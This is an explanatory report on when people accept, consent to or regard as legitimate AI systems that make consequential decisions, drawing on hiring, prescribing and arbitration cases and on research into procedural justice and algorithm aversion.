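# Consent and perceived legitimacy when AI makes consequential decisions

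## What does it mean to accept an AI as a decision-maker?

Employers, courts, arbitration bodies and health services now use artificial intelligence (AI) in important decisions about people, such as who gets an interview, wins a dispute or receives a medicine. Psychologists, lawyers, political scientists and philosophers study when the people affected go along with such decisions, when they think the decisions rightful, and whether going along amounts to agreeing. In ordinary speech, "accept" can mean any of these responses, which often causes confusion.

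A lawsuit in California shows why the term "decision-maker" needs defining. Derek Mobley alleges that screening software from Workday, which sells personnel software to employers, shut him out of more than 100 jobs before any employer considered him, as Hale reported in *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* (2026). More than 15,000 people have joined the age-discrimination part of the case. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to reject the wider classes the plaintiffs want, which by its own account could include millions of applicants. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" in the filing, which is summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It argues that each employer turns on and configures the features, and that there is no evidence its AI scored the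 people in the age-discrimination group. A hearing on the class action is due in March 2027, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

Whether Mobley accepted an AI's decision depends first on whether an AI made one. Mobley is a *decision subject*, the person whose outcome the decision settles. A recruiter who works with the software is a user, and a newspaper reader who follows the case is an observer. An *AI decision-maker* is a system whose output settles the outcome for a decision subject. A system that only informs a human, who then decides, is an adviser.

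### Advising, screening and deciding

AI advises when a human reads its output and then makes the decision. Most use of AI by judges appears to be of this kind. In late 2025, researchers at Northwestern University, working with the New York City Bar Association, surveyed 502 randomly selected US federal judges. LawNext's *Survey finds majority of federal judges have used AI in their work* (2026) reports that more than 60% of the 112 who replied had used generative AI (software that writes text on request) in their judicial work, but fewer than one in four used it daily or weekly. Nearly four in five of the judges surveyed did not reply, and those interested in AI may have been more likely to do so. The 60% figure also counts judges who tried a tool once the same as those who use one every day.

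AI screens when it sorts the cases first and a human decides only among those that come through. One of the Workday features in dispute compares a résumé with a job posting, another measures how well an application matches the opening, and a third brings up past applicants for recruiters. Software with such features can in effect reject people, even though none of the features sounds like rejection. If 400 people apply and the recruiter reads only the top 30 on the list, the software is an adviser for those 30 but the decision-maker for the other 370, because no human looks at them. Whether the recruiter stops at 30 depends on the recruiter's habits and workload, so one cannot tell from a description of the software alone which role it plays.

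An AI decides alone when its decision takes effect before any human has looked at the case. Utah has begun to allow this in medicine through a one-year pilot, launched by the company Nolla Health in September 2026, in which an app prescribes topical acne treatments. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes out. For the next 500, the app issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily, and after that physicians review only a weekly sample, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The same software thus moves from adviser to decision-maker within a year, and a patient would notice little difference.

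Formal responsibility is a poor guide to an AI's role in a decision. In an earlier Utah pilot, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. Once the pilot reaches its second phase, the AI may send renewals straight to the pharmacist. Each renewal will still carry a licensed physician's name because physicians set the protocol that the AI follows, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. In the first phase, a physician had to approve every renewal, but the AI may still have been making the decisions in practice. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle said that doctors were in the loop "but the AI is still doing all the work". Early data reported in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* suggest that he was overstating it. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew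 and asked for more information on the rest, and they thought the AI was too cautious in 31% of the cases it had declined. The sample was small and the physicians worked for the company, but the figures indicate that they did not simply approve whatever the AI recommended.

Arbitration, in which two parties submit a dispute to a private third person whose award binds them, raises the same difficulty. The American Arbitration Association, a large US provider, offers a tool that summarises the parties' submissions, analyses the issues and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator then reviews, revises and issues. The parties can correct the summaries but see neither the analysis nor the draft award, according to the association's *AI Arbitrator*, so they cannot tell how much the arbitrator changed. A Canadian ruling has set aside one arbitrator's award for relying too heavily on AI, and Law360's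 *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* discusses how much reliance is too much and how anyone would detect it. A sensible test is whether the human has the information, time and authority to reach a different result, and sometimes does so.

### Acceptance, legitimacy and consent

Four terms cover what people may mean when they say that someone accepts a decision-maker.

| Term | Definition | What would establish it |
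|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Going along with a decision or procedure, for whatever reason | Conduct: the person applies, complies, does not contest |
| Perceived legitimacy | The belief that a decision-maker is entitled to decide and that its decisions ought to be followed | The person's sincere answers about entitlement and duty |
| Normative legitimacy | Actually having the right to decide, whatever people believe | Moral and political argument, together with facts about how the decision-maker works |
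| Consent | An act by which a person authorises another to do what would otherwise wrong them or lack authority over them | What the person did, what they knew, and what else they could have done |

Any of these can occur without the others. Suppose an advertisement for an accounting job warns that software will score every application and that nobody will read those below the cut. One applicant thinks no employer has the right to judge people this way, but she applies because her rent is due. She accepts the procedure while regarding it as illegitimate, and an employer who only counted applications would not notice her objection. Another reader thinks employers may choose staff however they like, so he regards the procedure as legitimate, but he dislikes the idea of a machine scoring him and looks for work elsewhere.

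People can also be wrong about whether a decision-maker is legitimate. An applicant may believe that hiring software is fair and that the employer is entitled to use it, even though the software marks down everyone over fifty. Her belief does not give the employer a right to sort people by age. Other applicants may be convinced that a screen is rigged when it is lawful and accurate and a human is available to hear appeals. Some political theorists do hold that the right to decide depends on the views of the people subject to the decisions, but they generally mean what those people could reasonably accept on reflection, which an opinion poll does not measure.

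Without the warning in the advertisement, the applicant uploads her résumé and is rejected without knowing about the software. She has accepted the outcome only in the sense that she did nothing about it. She has not consented to the software, because nobody can authorise something they have never heard of. If the website had made her tick a box, that might have authorised the software's use, depending on what she understood and how free she was to refuse. Even with valid consent, she can permit the employer to score her own application but not to treat other applicants unfairly.

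Consent can also outlast acceptance. Suppose a builder and a client agree in their contract that an arbitrator will settle any dispute. The builder loses, rejects the award and refuses to pay, but his earlier consent to arbitration still entitles the client to insist on payment.

A criminal court judge is the standard example of legitimacy without consent. Nobody asks defendants to agree to the judge's authority, yet they may well think the judge is entitled to try them, and most people would agree. The usual reasons are that judges are appointed by law, must hear both sides and can be corrected by a higher court. So a lack of consent does not by itself discredit an AI decision-maker, but anyone who defends one without consent must still explain what takes consent's place.

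People disagree about whether an AI can draw its authority to decide from the institution that uses it. On one view, an institution with the right to make a decision may choose how to make it, whether with clerks, forms or software. On the opposing view, people gave judges and arbitrators authority on the understanding that a person would exercise judgment, so they cannot pass that authority on to a machine. US arbitration law leaves room for both views. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, points out in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) that the governing 1925 statute requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms, which might seem to cover an agreement to let a machine decide. She nonetheless doubts that courts would enforce an award that no human had signed off on.

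### Who hands the decision to the AI

Sometimes the people subject to a decision choose to delegate it to an AI. The American Arbitration Association's AI tool is used only if both parties opt in, and otherwise the case goes to ordinary arbitration. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the tool had yet to produce an award as of March 2026, in part because both sides have to agree to it. This is weak evidence of distrust, since the tool was only a few months old and took only two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone. But it does illustrate how requiring real consent can limit how much a provider's tool is used.

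Far more often, an institution delegates the decision. An employer buys screening software, or a hospital or insurer adopts a system for sorting cases. The contract is between the institution and the vendor, and the applicant or patient has no part in it. Workday says that more than 11,500 organisations use its software, though this figure covers all its products and doesn't show how many organisations switch on the AI features. If one of them screens applicants with AI, an applicant can avoid it only by not applying, and only if she knows about it. Most consequential AI decisions are delegated by institutions in this way, so the subject's consent is often never sought.

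A public can also delegate through its legislature or bodies the legislature sets up. Utah's legislature created its Office of AI Policy in 2024 and empowered it to relax a rule for one named company for a limited time, provided that the agency regulating the field also signs. Patients in the prescribing pilots choose to sign up, and they can ask for a human at any point without giving a reason. Despite this apparent authorisation by both the state and the patients, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which oversees the state's physicians, objected in April 2026 that the state had gone ahead with Doctronic without consulting it, and called for the programme's immediate suspension. The office has since set up a joint working group with the board. The board's complaint was that the wrong people had authorised the pilot, so patients' consent could not resolve it.

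These forms of delegation can conflict. In January 2026 the California Senate approved a bill that would bar arbitrators from delegating their decisions to generative AI, and the bill then went to the Assembly. If such a ban makes no exception for parties who agree to let AI decide their dispute, the public's refusal overrides their consent.

### How researchers measure acceptance

Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 works on public attitudes to AI and found that researchers often use "perception", "attitude", "opinion", "acceptance" and "trust" interchangeably. They define acceptance as willingness to use AI. This definition fits a person choosing a chatbot, but not a job applicant rejected by an AI, because the applicant isn't the one using it. They also warn against confusing normative aspirations with empirical findings, as happens when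 someone treats evidence that people trust a system as evidence that it deserves their trust.

Nearly 60% of the reviewed works relied on surveys. A survey with a well-drawn sample can show what share of a population says it would approve of AI in hiring, and whether young people say so more often than older people, but it cannot easily show why. Answers also depend on how questions are worded. The same respondent may call a procedure illegitimate and, one question later, say she would apply anyway.

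Survey experiments, which made up 12.4% of the works, are better at isolating causes. In a *vignette experiment*, each participant reads a short description of a case, and the researcher varies the details at random. Half might read that a manager rejected an accountant's application and half that software did, with every other word the same. Because participants are assigned to the two groups at random, a difference in average fairness ratings larger than chance would produce comes from that change in the text. It is harder to tell why the change affects ratings, because readers will guess how accurate the software is if the description doesn't say. A low rating may then reflect a belief that software makes more mistakes, rather than an objection to software as such.

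A *conjoint experiment* varies many features at once. Participants choose between two hiring procedures that differ at random in who decides, whether an appeal is possible, how long the answer takes and how often the procedure errs. The effect of a feature is a difference between two shares:

effect of a human decider = (share of human-decided procedures that participants chose) − (share of AI-decided procedures that they chose)

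Randomly varying the other features averages out their influence. If, to invent figures, participants chose 58% of the procedures with a human decision-maker and 42% of those with an AI, the effect would be 16 percentage points. The method is good at showing trade-offs, such as how many extra errors people would accept to keep a human in charge. The result is easy to misread because the 58% is a share of procedures, not people. A minority who always pick the human can produce it even when most participants lean slightly towards the AI.

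A *field experiment* tests how people respond to a real decision. An employer might tell a random half of its applicants that software will assess them, then compare how many in each half finish the application. This measures acceptance in the strict sense, as what people do when something is at stake. It reveals little about what they believe, because applicants who need the job will finish the form even if they object to the software. The result also comes from only one employer's applicants, and some decisions would be hard to study this way because, for example, courts are unlikely to assign defendants randomly to an AI judge.

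Most participants in surveys, vignettes and conjoint experiments are observers, and decision subjects are likely to answer differently. A subject knows whether she won or lost, and losing can make her think worse of the procedure. She may also need the job or the medicine badly enough to accept something that an observer would condemn. The bias can run in either direction, since a patient facing a two-month wait may welcome a system that a healthy respondent finds alarming. Asking participants to imagine themselves as the applicant narrows the gap somewhat, but their answers have no consequences for them. The literature still leans towards observers. Of the works that Biały and colleagues reviewed, 99 dealt with AI in general rather than a particular use of it, although a search for studies of "public" attitudes was bound to find many of that kind. Observers in an experiment also have information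 that subjects may lack. The researcher tells them that software rejected the applicant, whereas Mobley and his fellow plaintiffs are still trying to prove that software rejected them.

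## Why do people accept decisions that go against them?

People who lose a case or miss out on a job tend to think worse of whoever made the decision, but many comply anyway, and some say they were treated fairly. Psychologists and legal scholars explain much of this through *procedural justice*, the fairness of how a decision is made rather than of its outcome. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) reviews research in which even defendants given long prison sentences thought better of the authorities if they saw the decision-makers as honest and the process as fair.

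Procedure also seems to matter most to losers. In *An Integrative Framework*, Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) found that fair procedure affects people's reactions more when the outcome is unfavourable. Losers have more reason than winners to ask how a decision was made, since they might have won under a better procedure.

A court programme in New Jersey shows how much some people want a hearing. In the 1980s the state tried to clear a backlog by sending car-accident claims of up to $15,000 to compulsory arbitration, whose awards either side could reject, but cases took longer. The share settled privately fell from 92% to 45%, because many people who would once have settled went to a hearing. MacCoun, who worked on the evaluation, reports that their most common reason was to "tell my side of the story", which they rated as more important than winning or saving money. People may overstate such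 motives in a survey, but these litigants had also chosen a hearing when they could have settled.

### Control over the process and control over the decision

The research began with *Procedural Justice* (1975), a book by the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker. They distinguished *process control*, a party's control over the presentation of evidence and arguments, from *decision control*, a party's control over the final outcome. Procedures divide the two differently:

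| Procedure, in idealised form | Who controls the evidence and arguments | Who controls the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | The parties | The parties |
| Mediation | The parties and the mediator | The parties |
| Adversarial trial | The parties | The judge |
| Autocratic or inquisitorial hearing | The judge | The judge |

Software that screens job applicants comes closest to the last row. An applicant writes her own résumé, but the employer chooses the questions, and the employer and vendor together decide which answers count.

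In one of Thibaut and Walker's simulated trials, students faced a charge of business espionage. The experimenters led some to believe they were guilty and others that they were innocent, and told the rest nothing about their guilt. Each student then went through an adversarial or an inquisitorial trial and was found guilty or not guilty. Both the participants and the students who watched favoured the adversarial trial, according to *Procedural Justice*, Diamond and Zeisel's 1977 review of Thibaut and Walker's book. Students from the United States, England, France and Germany also preferred it when they could choose among four procedures. The French and German results matter because those students had not grown up with adversarial courts.

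A further experiment tested three features that might make the adversarial trial attractive: there are two lawyers instead of one, each lawyer sides with a client rather than with the judge, and clients choose their lawyers. Each feature raised participants' satisfaction by about the same amount, but observers cared only about having a second lawyer. Studies of AI that rely on observers may therefore underestimate how much it matters to the person affected by a decision to have someone on her side.

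*Procedure* (1976), by LaTour, Houlden and colleagues including Thibaut and Walker, widened the comparison to 12 procedures. It gave 256 students, half in North Carolina and half in Hamburg, an assault case in which ten pieces of evidence favoured one side and four the other. The winning side would receive five dollars. The students read descriptions of the procedures without their usual names, so that words like "judge" and "mediation" would not sway them. In both countries, students distinguished the procedures mainly by whether a third party controlled the decision. They tended to rate a procedure as fairer if it gave the parties more opportunity to present evidence or more control over the decision.

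Control over the hearing (process control) and control over the outcome (decision control) often go together in real procedures, so it takes an experiment to separate their effects. In *Decision Control and Process Control Effect Procedural Fairness*, researchers put 119 students in an apparent conflict and varied how much control they had over the hearing, whether the result was binding, and whether it favored them. Students with more process control judged the procedure fairer whether or not the result was binding. This is encouraging for judges and arbitrators, who must make the decision themselves but can still let the parties present their case.

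Diamond and Zeisel doubted that the early experiments could show which country's courts are best. They doubted that college students could stand in for the public. They also objected that some laboratory versions of continental trials left everything to the judge, whereas in real ones lawyers for both sides propose evidence and question witnesses. They called these laboratory versions "only parodies of the real world". This second objection has less force for AI, because some automated interviews do work much like the laboratory trials. The system asks its own questions, stops when it has enough answers and hears from no lawyer.

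Thibaut and Walker explained the appeal of process control mainly by its usefulness. On this *instrumental account*, people want to present their own evidence because it improves their chance of a correct or favourable result. One of their experiments supports part of this reasoning. They biased some decision-makers by reading them earlier cases in which similar conduct was mostly unlawful, and then presented fifty facts, half for each side. The bias affected verdicts less when two opposing presenters delivered the facts than when one presenter delivered them all. But MacCoun notes that the adversarial procedure also gave decision-makers a less balanced picture of the available facts than they got when a neutral investigator collected them.

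In 1978 Thibaut and Walker proposed using inquisitorial procedures for disputes about what is true and adversarial ones for conflicts of interest. On this view, an AI decision-maker might be acceptable for checking whether an applicant holds a nursing licence but not for dividing the cost of a late building project. MacCoun finds the distinction hard to sustain in practice. In hiring, for example, whether a candidate would do the job well is partly a question of fact, but how much to value experience over training is a choice that favours some applicants over others.

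### Leventhal's six criteria

Control is only one thing that people might want from a procedure. In 1980 the psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed six criteria of procedural fairness, which Tyler, in *What Is Procedural Justice?* (1988), defined and then compared with Thibaut and Walker's. Each one can apply to an automated decision, such as a hiring screen:

| Criterion | What it requires | What it would mean for a hiring screen |
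|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Similar treatment across people and over time | Two identical résumés get the same score, even if one arrives after a software update |
| Bias suppression | No favouritism or other outside bias | Age does not affect the score, either directly or through a stand-in such as graduation year |
| Accuracy | Decisions of objectively high quality | People with high scores do the job better than people with low scores would have |
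| Correctability | Opportunities to correct unfair or mistaken decisions | An applicant can discover that the software misread her résumé and get the error fixed |
| Representativeness | Involvement of the people affected | Applicants can add facts that the form leaves out, and have some say in what the screen measures |
| Ethicality | Agreement with general standards of fairness and morality | The employer does not deceive applicants or collect data about them in secret |

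Software has an advantage in consistency, but consistency does not guarantee accuracy. *Procedural Justice* (1996), a paper on business regulation, likens consistency to what scientists call reliability and accuracy to what they call validity. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high is reliable but not valid. A hiring screen that rejects everyone with a two-year career gap is consistent, whether or not such gaps predict how well a person works.

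The criteria can also conflict. Tyler's example is criminal sentencing, where a judge who wants to fit each punishment to the defendant must be free to give different sentences for the same crime. An employer faces the same conflict with the applicant who spent those two years nursing a parent. A recruiter who makes an exception for her may decide her case better, but other applicants with gaps could fairly ask why they did not get one.

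Tyler, a psychologist, studied which criteria people use to judge whether authorities act fairly. In the spring of 1984 he interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone and analysed the answers of the 652 who had had substantial dealings with the police or courts in the past year. Seven things independently affected whether they thought the authorities had acted fairly: the authorities' effort to be fair, their honesty, their ethical conduct, people's opportunity to state their case, the quality of the decision, the chance to correct errors, and the absence of bias.

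Consistency is missing from Tyler's list, although earlier studies had found it to be the most important of Leventhal's criteria, perhaps because a driver at a traffic stop seldom knows how the officer treated the previous driver. If so, people may give an AI little credit for consistency unless they can compare their own cases with others. Effort, honesty and ethical conduct are harder to attribute to software than to a police officer, so people might instead ask whether the institution using the software, such as an employer or a court, was trying to be fair. Tyler found that the importance of the criteria varied with the situation rather than with the kind of person interviewed, so a ranking that holds for traffic stops may not hold for medicine or hiring.

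### Does voice matter when it cannot change the outcome?

In 1977 the psychologist Robert Folger introduced the term *voice* to this research, meaning the chance to present one's case before a decision is made. On the instrumental account, people value voice because what they say might change the result. If that were the only reason, they would not value a chance to speak once the decision was final.

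In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), the psychologists Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley gave 179 undergraduates a task and set a target for how much each should complete. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the target, some could give it only afterwards, and the rest could not give it at all. Students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards, when the target was already fixed, still rated it fairer than those who never spoke did.

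Students who spoke after the target was set saw the
process as fairer than those who did not speak, even though their opinions came too late to affect the target. This is evidence against a purely instrumental account. Speaking beforehand had a larger benefit, which suggests that influence matters as well. How much control students felt they had explained some of the benefit of voice but not all of it. A defender of the instrumental account could reply that students who spoke late still hoped the experimenter would relent. That might explain part of the result, but then the students' sense of control should have explained more of the effect.

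Voice alone is not enough. People must also feel that someone has heard them and that their participation is not a sham, as *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) notes in its review of this research. A later section covers whether empty or staged voice can still win people over, which is a question about safeguards.

### The relational account

Voice may have value beyond its influence on the result. According to the *relational account*, which Lind and Tyler developed in the late 1980s and early 1990s, this is because people treat a procedure as evidence of their *standing*, meaning their place as respected members of a group. An official who listens to someone shows that her view deserves attention. If he cuts her off, he can make her feel that she doesn't count, even if he then decides in her favour.

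According to the relational account, people look for four things. They want *neutrality*, meaning that the decision-maker applies the rules evenly and relies on facts. They want *respect*, meaning politeness and attention to their rights. They want signs of *trustworthy motives*, meaning evidence that the decision-maker is trying to do right by them. Through all of these, they want confirmation of their standing. Tyler and a colleague, in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, later grouped voice and neutrality as fairness of decision-making, and trust and respect as fairness of interpersonal treatment.

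The relational account explains why people can lose a hearing and still leave satisfied, since their standing can remain intact. It also explains why a small discourtesy can cause lasting anger. But most of the evidence for it also fits an instrumental reading, because a judge who listens is more likely to get the facts right. *How Do the Courts Create Popular Legitimacy?* describes the possibility that people use the fairness of a court's procedures to judge whether it has found the truth and punished justly. On that view, respect and neutrality matter as clues to accuracy. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to tell people how accurate the decision-maker is and then see whether they still care how it treats them.

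Cropanzano and colleagues (2001), who reviewed research on fairness at work, add a third account, the *moral virtues* model, in which people care about fairness because they think it is right, even when they gain neither money nor status from it. This would help explain why observers object when strangers are treated unfairly.

MacCoun concludes from the relational account that if respectful treatment makes people more willing to accept bad outcomes, an authority can use it to exploit them. An official can raise perceived legitimacy by being polite, without doing anything to earn normative legitimacy.

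### From fair treatment to compliance

Tyler used these findings to build a wider theory of why people obey authorities. In this theory, fair treatment leads people to regard an authority as legitimate, and they then comply with its decisions even when nobody is watching. Such compliance would be valuable to any institution, because enforcing every decision by threat is expensive.

Tyler studied defendants in traffic and misdemeanour courts in *The Role of Perceived Injustice in Defendants' Evaluations of Their Courtroom Experience*. He found that the outcome of a defendant's case explained nothing more about the defendant's attitude to judges and courts once he had accounted for perceived fairness. But his measure of fairness covered both the outcome and the procedure, so the result does not show that procedure alone was responsible. Evidence on more distant institutions was mixed until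 *Governing Amid Diversity* found that judgments about fair procedure also affected the perceived legitimacy of a national political institution. It also found that people of different ethnicity, sex, income and ideology judged procedures by the same criteria.

Attitudes do not prove that people will comply, so studies of behaviour are more useful. Lind and three colleagues studied litigants with money at stake who had been through compulsory arbitration in federal courts in nine states and could accept the award or demand a trial. MacCoun reports that acceptance was more strongly associated with how fair litigants thought the procedure was (a coefficient of 0.47) than with the size of the award (0.20). The coefficients are on a common scale, and each is estimated with the other factor held fixed.

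Even so, the arbitration study is correlational, because nobody randomly assigned litigants to fair and unfair hearings. Trust in the courts may lead a litigant both to describe her hearing as fair and to accept the award, in which case improving the hearing would not affect whether she accepts it. The criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep raised this objection in *Procedural Justice and Legal Compliance* (2017). They accepted that people who report fair treatment also tend to see the police as legitimate and obey the law, but found little evidence that changing how the police treat people affects either their view of the police or their compliance.

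Tyler's reply, *Procedural Justice and Policing* (2017), argued that the critics had judged too soon and considered too narrow a range of evidence, since research in courts, workplaces and laboratories also supports the theory. MacCoun had made a similar case in 2005. By then, experimenters had directly manipulated most of the important variables, including bias, process control and the decision itself, and the basic effect had appeared in dozens of settings. This is good evidence that fair procedure changes people's judgments of fairness, but weaker evidence about whether they obey the law months later, which laboratory experiments can hardly measure.

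Randomised trials in policing have given mixed results. In Queensland, Lorraine Mazerolle and colleagues (2013) had officers follow a script designed to convey fairness and respect at randomly chosen roadside breath tests, and drivers who heard the script thought better of the police. A similar trial in Scotland by Sarah MacQueen and Ben Bradford (2015) did not reproduce the benefit. David Weisburd and colleagues (2022) ran a larger trial at 120 high-crime locations in three US cities, in which some officers received a week of training in procedural justice. Crime fell by 14% relative to the locations with untrained officers, and residents were less likely to say that the police harassed people, but residents' ratings of police legitimacy did not differ significantly.

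The US result does not fit easily with Tyler's chain, because behaviour changed without a detectable change in the belief that should have produced it. The survey may have missed a small change, especially among residents who never met the officers. Or fair treatment may reduce crime in some other way, such as by preventing confrontations. Either way, it is unwise to assume that making AI decisions feel fairer will give an institution more legitimacy, and therefore more compliance.

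Compliance also means something different for many AI decisions than it does in policing. A party who loses in arbitration can refuse to pay, but a rejected job applicant has no order to obey. She can withhold acceptance mainly by complaining, suing or no longer applying.

### Two predictions about AI

The instrumental and relational accounts lead to different predictions about AI decision-makers. If people value fair procedure because it prevents and corrects errors, they should accept an AI once they believe it is accurate and unbiased, and they would want a hearing only if they had information the system lacked. But if they value it because it expresses their standing, accuracy alone will not be enough. A job applicant might agree that the software judges candidates better than any recruiter and still resent that nobody thought she was worth ten minutes of their time.

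Vignette experiments by Chen and colleagues provide some early evidence. Participants rated proceedings before a human judge as fairer than those before an AI judge. Beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness explained more of this difference than beliefs about whether the litigant had a voice or the judge understood her. This favours the instrumental account, though the analysis was exploratory and participants were reading about other people's cases. Participants also rated AI proceedings as fairer when the litigant had a hearing, which both accounts can explain.

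It is hard to find a result that would decide between the two accounts. People who reject an AI that researchers describe as accurate may simply not believe the description, so a good test must also measure how accurate they think it is. People who accept an AI may still care about their standing, because they may judge that standing by how the institution behaves. A patient who gets a prescription tonight instead of waiting two months may feel that the health service has taken her seriously, whereas an applicant who gets an automatic rejection within a minute may feel that the employer has not. A 2026 hiring study, described in the section on job applicants, tests the two accounts against each other. Lind, Kanfer and Earley's experiment suggests that both predictions will turn out partly right. If so, greater accuracy should make people more willing to accept AI decisions, but some objections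 would remain even if the AI made no mistakes.

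## When do people prefer an AI's judgment to a human's?

People consider more than accuracy when choosing between an algorithm's judgment and a human's. In this research, an *algorithm* is any step-by-step procedure for turning information into a judgment, from a simple scoring formula to a modern AI system. Researchers have known since the 1950s that simple formulas beat experts at many prediction tasks, yet people often still choose the expert. *Algorithm aversion* is psychologists' term for preferring human judgment even where an algorithm does at least as well. The opposite preference is *algorithm appreciation*. Experiments have found both preferences, partly because participants were given different tasks.

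### Aversion, appreciation and the type of task

The best-known evidence of aversion comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In the first of its five studies, 361 people played a business school admissions officer. They read eight facts about a real former applicant, such as test scores and interview quality, and predicted how well that person had done compared with classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts. Some participants first saw the results of 15 of the model's predictions, some saw the results of 15 of their own, some saw both, and the rest saw neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine their bonus in ten further rounds.

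Participants who had watched the model make predictions were less likely to bet on it, although it would have earned them an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for their own predictions. The result held when the human forecaster was a stranger, and in a different task, ranking US states by number of airline passengers, where people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's. Of the participants who saw both the model and the human make predictions, 83% had seen the model do better.

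Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake, but one measure in their largest study complicates this. People with no experience of the task expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves about 17. Those who had watched the model expected it to get 15 right, and those who had seen their own results expected to get 8 right, so both estimates fell by about half. Yet people's general confidence in the model dropped, while their confidence in themselves hardly changed. They seem to have noticed their own errors but lost less confidence over them than over the model's.

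The effect could also be modest. Among participants in that study who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, 63% of those who had not seen it perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference by studying advice. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. Everyone was told 163 pounds, one pound below the truth. Half read that the figure was the average guess of earlier participants, and half that an algorithm had calculated it from such guesses. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

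weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

In several experiments, people relied more on advice when it was attributed to an algorithm than when it was attributed to other people. When participants revised an estimate in pounds after seeing advice, they moved an average of 45% of the way toward an algorithm's number, but only 30% when the same number was attributed to people. The pattern also held when they predicted the rank of pop songs and whether one stranger would find another attractive. Researchers in the field who were asked to forecast the result of the attraction experiment expected participants to rely less on the algorithm.

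Participants preferred algorithms less strongly when the alternative was their own judgment. Logg and colleagues reused the airline task without showing anyone past performance. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% bet on the algorithm, but only 66% did so when the alternative was their own. The experts tested, 70 US national security professionals, gave little weight to advice from any source, and with algorithmic advice they forecast world events less accurately than members of the public did.

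The two papers are compatible because, as Logg and colleagues point out, Dietvorst's participants also favoured the algorithm, or were indifferent, until they saw it make mistakes. Rejected job applicants fit neither case, since they rarely see a system's record but do see one decision about themselves, which they may well consider a mistake.

A third line of research looks at the kind of task. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Let the Machine Decide*, placed Facebook advertisements for dating or financial advice from either a person or an algorithm. For dating advice, 2.1% of viewers clicked when the adviser was human and 0.5% when it was an algorithm. For financial advice the rates were 1.8% and 1.6%, too close to count as different. They attribute this pattern to how *objective* a task seems, meaning how much it depends on measurable facts rather than opinion or intuition. Clicks measure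 real behaviour, but Facebook's software influences who sees an advertisement, so different versions may have reached different kinds of people.

How objective a task seems depends partly on its description. People relied more on an algorithm to predict a stock index when they read that numerical indicators drive prices than when they read that feelings do. The gap almost vanished when they also read that algorithms can create art and recognise emotions. A company could sell a hiring algorithm by describing choosing staff as a measurement problem, without improving the algorithm.

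### What two meta-analyses found

The meta-analysis *AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. Under its proposed *capability–personalization framework*, people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than humans at making the decision and see no need for *personalization*, meaning attention to the individual's circumstances.

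The studies covered 93 kinds of decision, from estimating the period of a painting to diagnosing cancer. To test the framework, coders rated each kind on both questions, according to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*. The researchers then compared average preferences across the four combinations of ratings.

They express these preferences as *Cohen's d*, a standard measure of the size of a difference:

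d = (average response to AI − average response to humans) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual responses vary. Dividing by it lets researchers compare a study that used a five-point scale with one that used a hundred-point scale. A positive d means that people favoured AI, and a negative d that they favoured humans. The averages below come from Qin and colleagues' supplementary analysis, which leaves out eight outliers:

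| | Personalization seen as unnecessary | Personalization seen as necessary |
|---|---|---|
| AI seen as more capable | +0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI not seen as more capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

People favoured AI in only one of the four cells, as the framework predicts. The main analysis also fit this pattern, with an average of +0.27 in that cell and −0.50 across the other three. Classifying decisions by how analytical or emotional they were did not reliably predict where people would prefer AI. This is some evidence against explanations based on objectivity alone, although "analytical" and "objective" do not mean quite the same thing.

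Results vary widely around these averages. Even in the favourable cell, a new study could plausibly find anything from slight aversion (−0.14) to strong appreciation (0.67). The coders also rated capability and personalization themselves, and they may have seen a decision differently from the participants who faced it. In an example from MIT Sloan's article, a recruiter may regard ranking résumés as impersonal work while applicants regard their applications as very personal. The framework would then predict that the recruiter welcomes the software and the applicants resent it. The section on medical decisions covers a similar worry that psychologists have studied, that a machine will overlook what is unique about a patient.

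Qin and colleagues also tested *moderators*, features of a study or its setting that go with larger or smaller effects. Appreciation was stronger for physical robots than for software, and for attitudes than for behaviour. It was also stronger when each participant judged only an AI or only a human, and in countries with low unemployment. Aversion was stronger in countries with more education and internet use. Lu suggests in MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) that people who fear being replaced by AI are less likely to embrace it. That would explain the unemployment result, but countries differ in many other ways. The difference between attitudes and behaviour matters more here, because favourable survey answers may overstate how readily people would use an AI.

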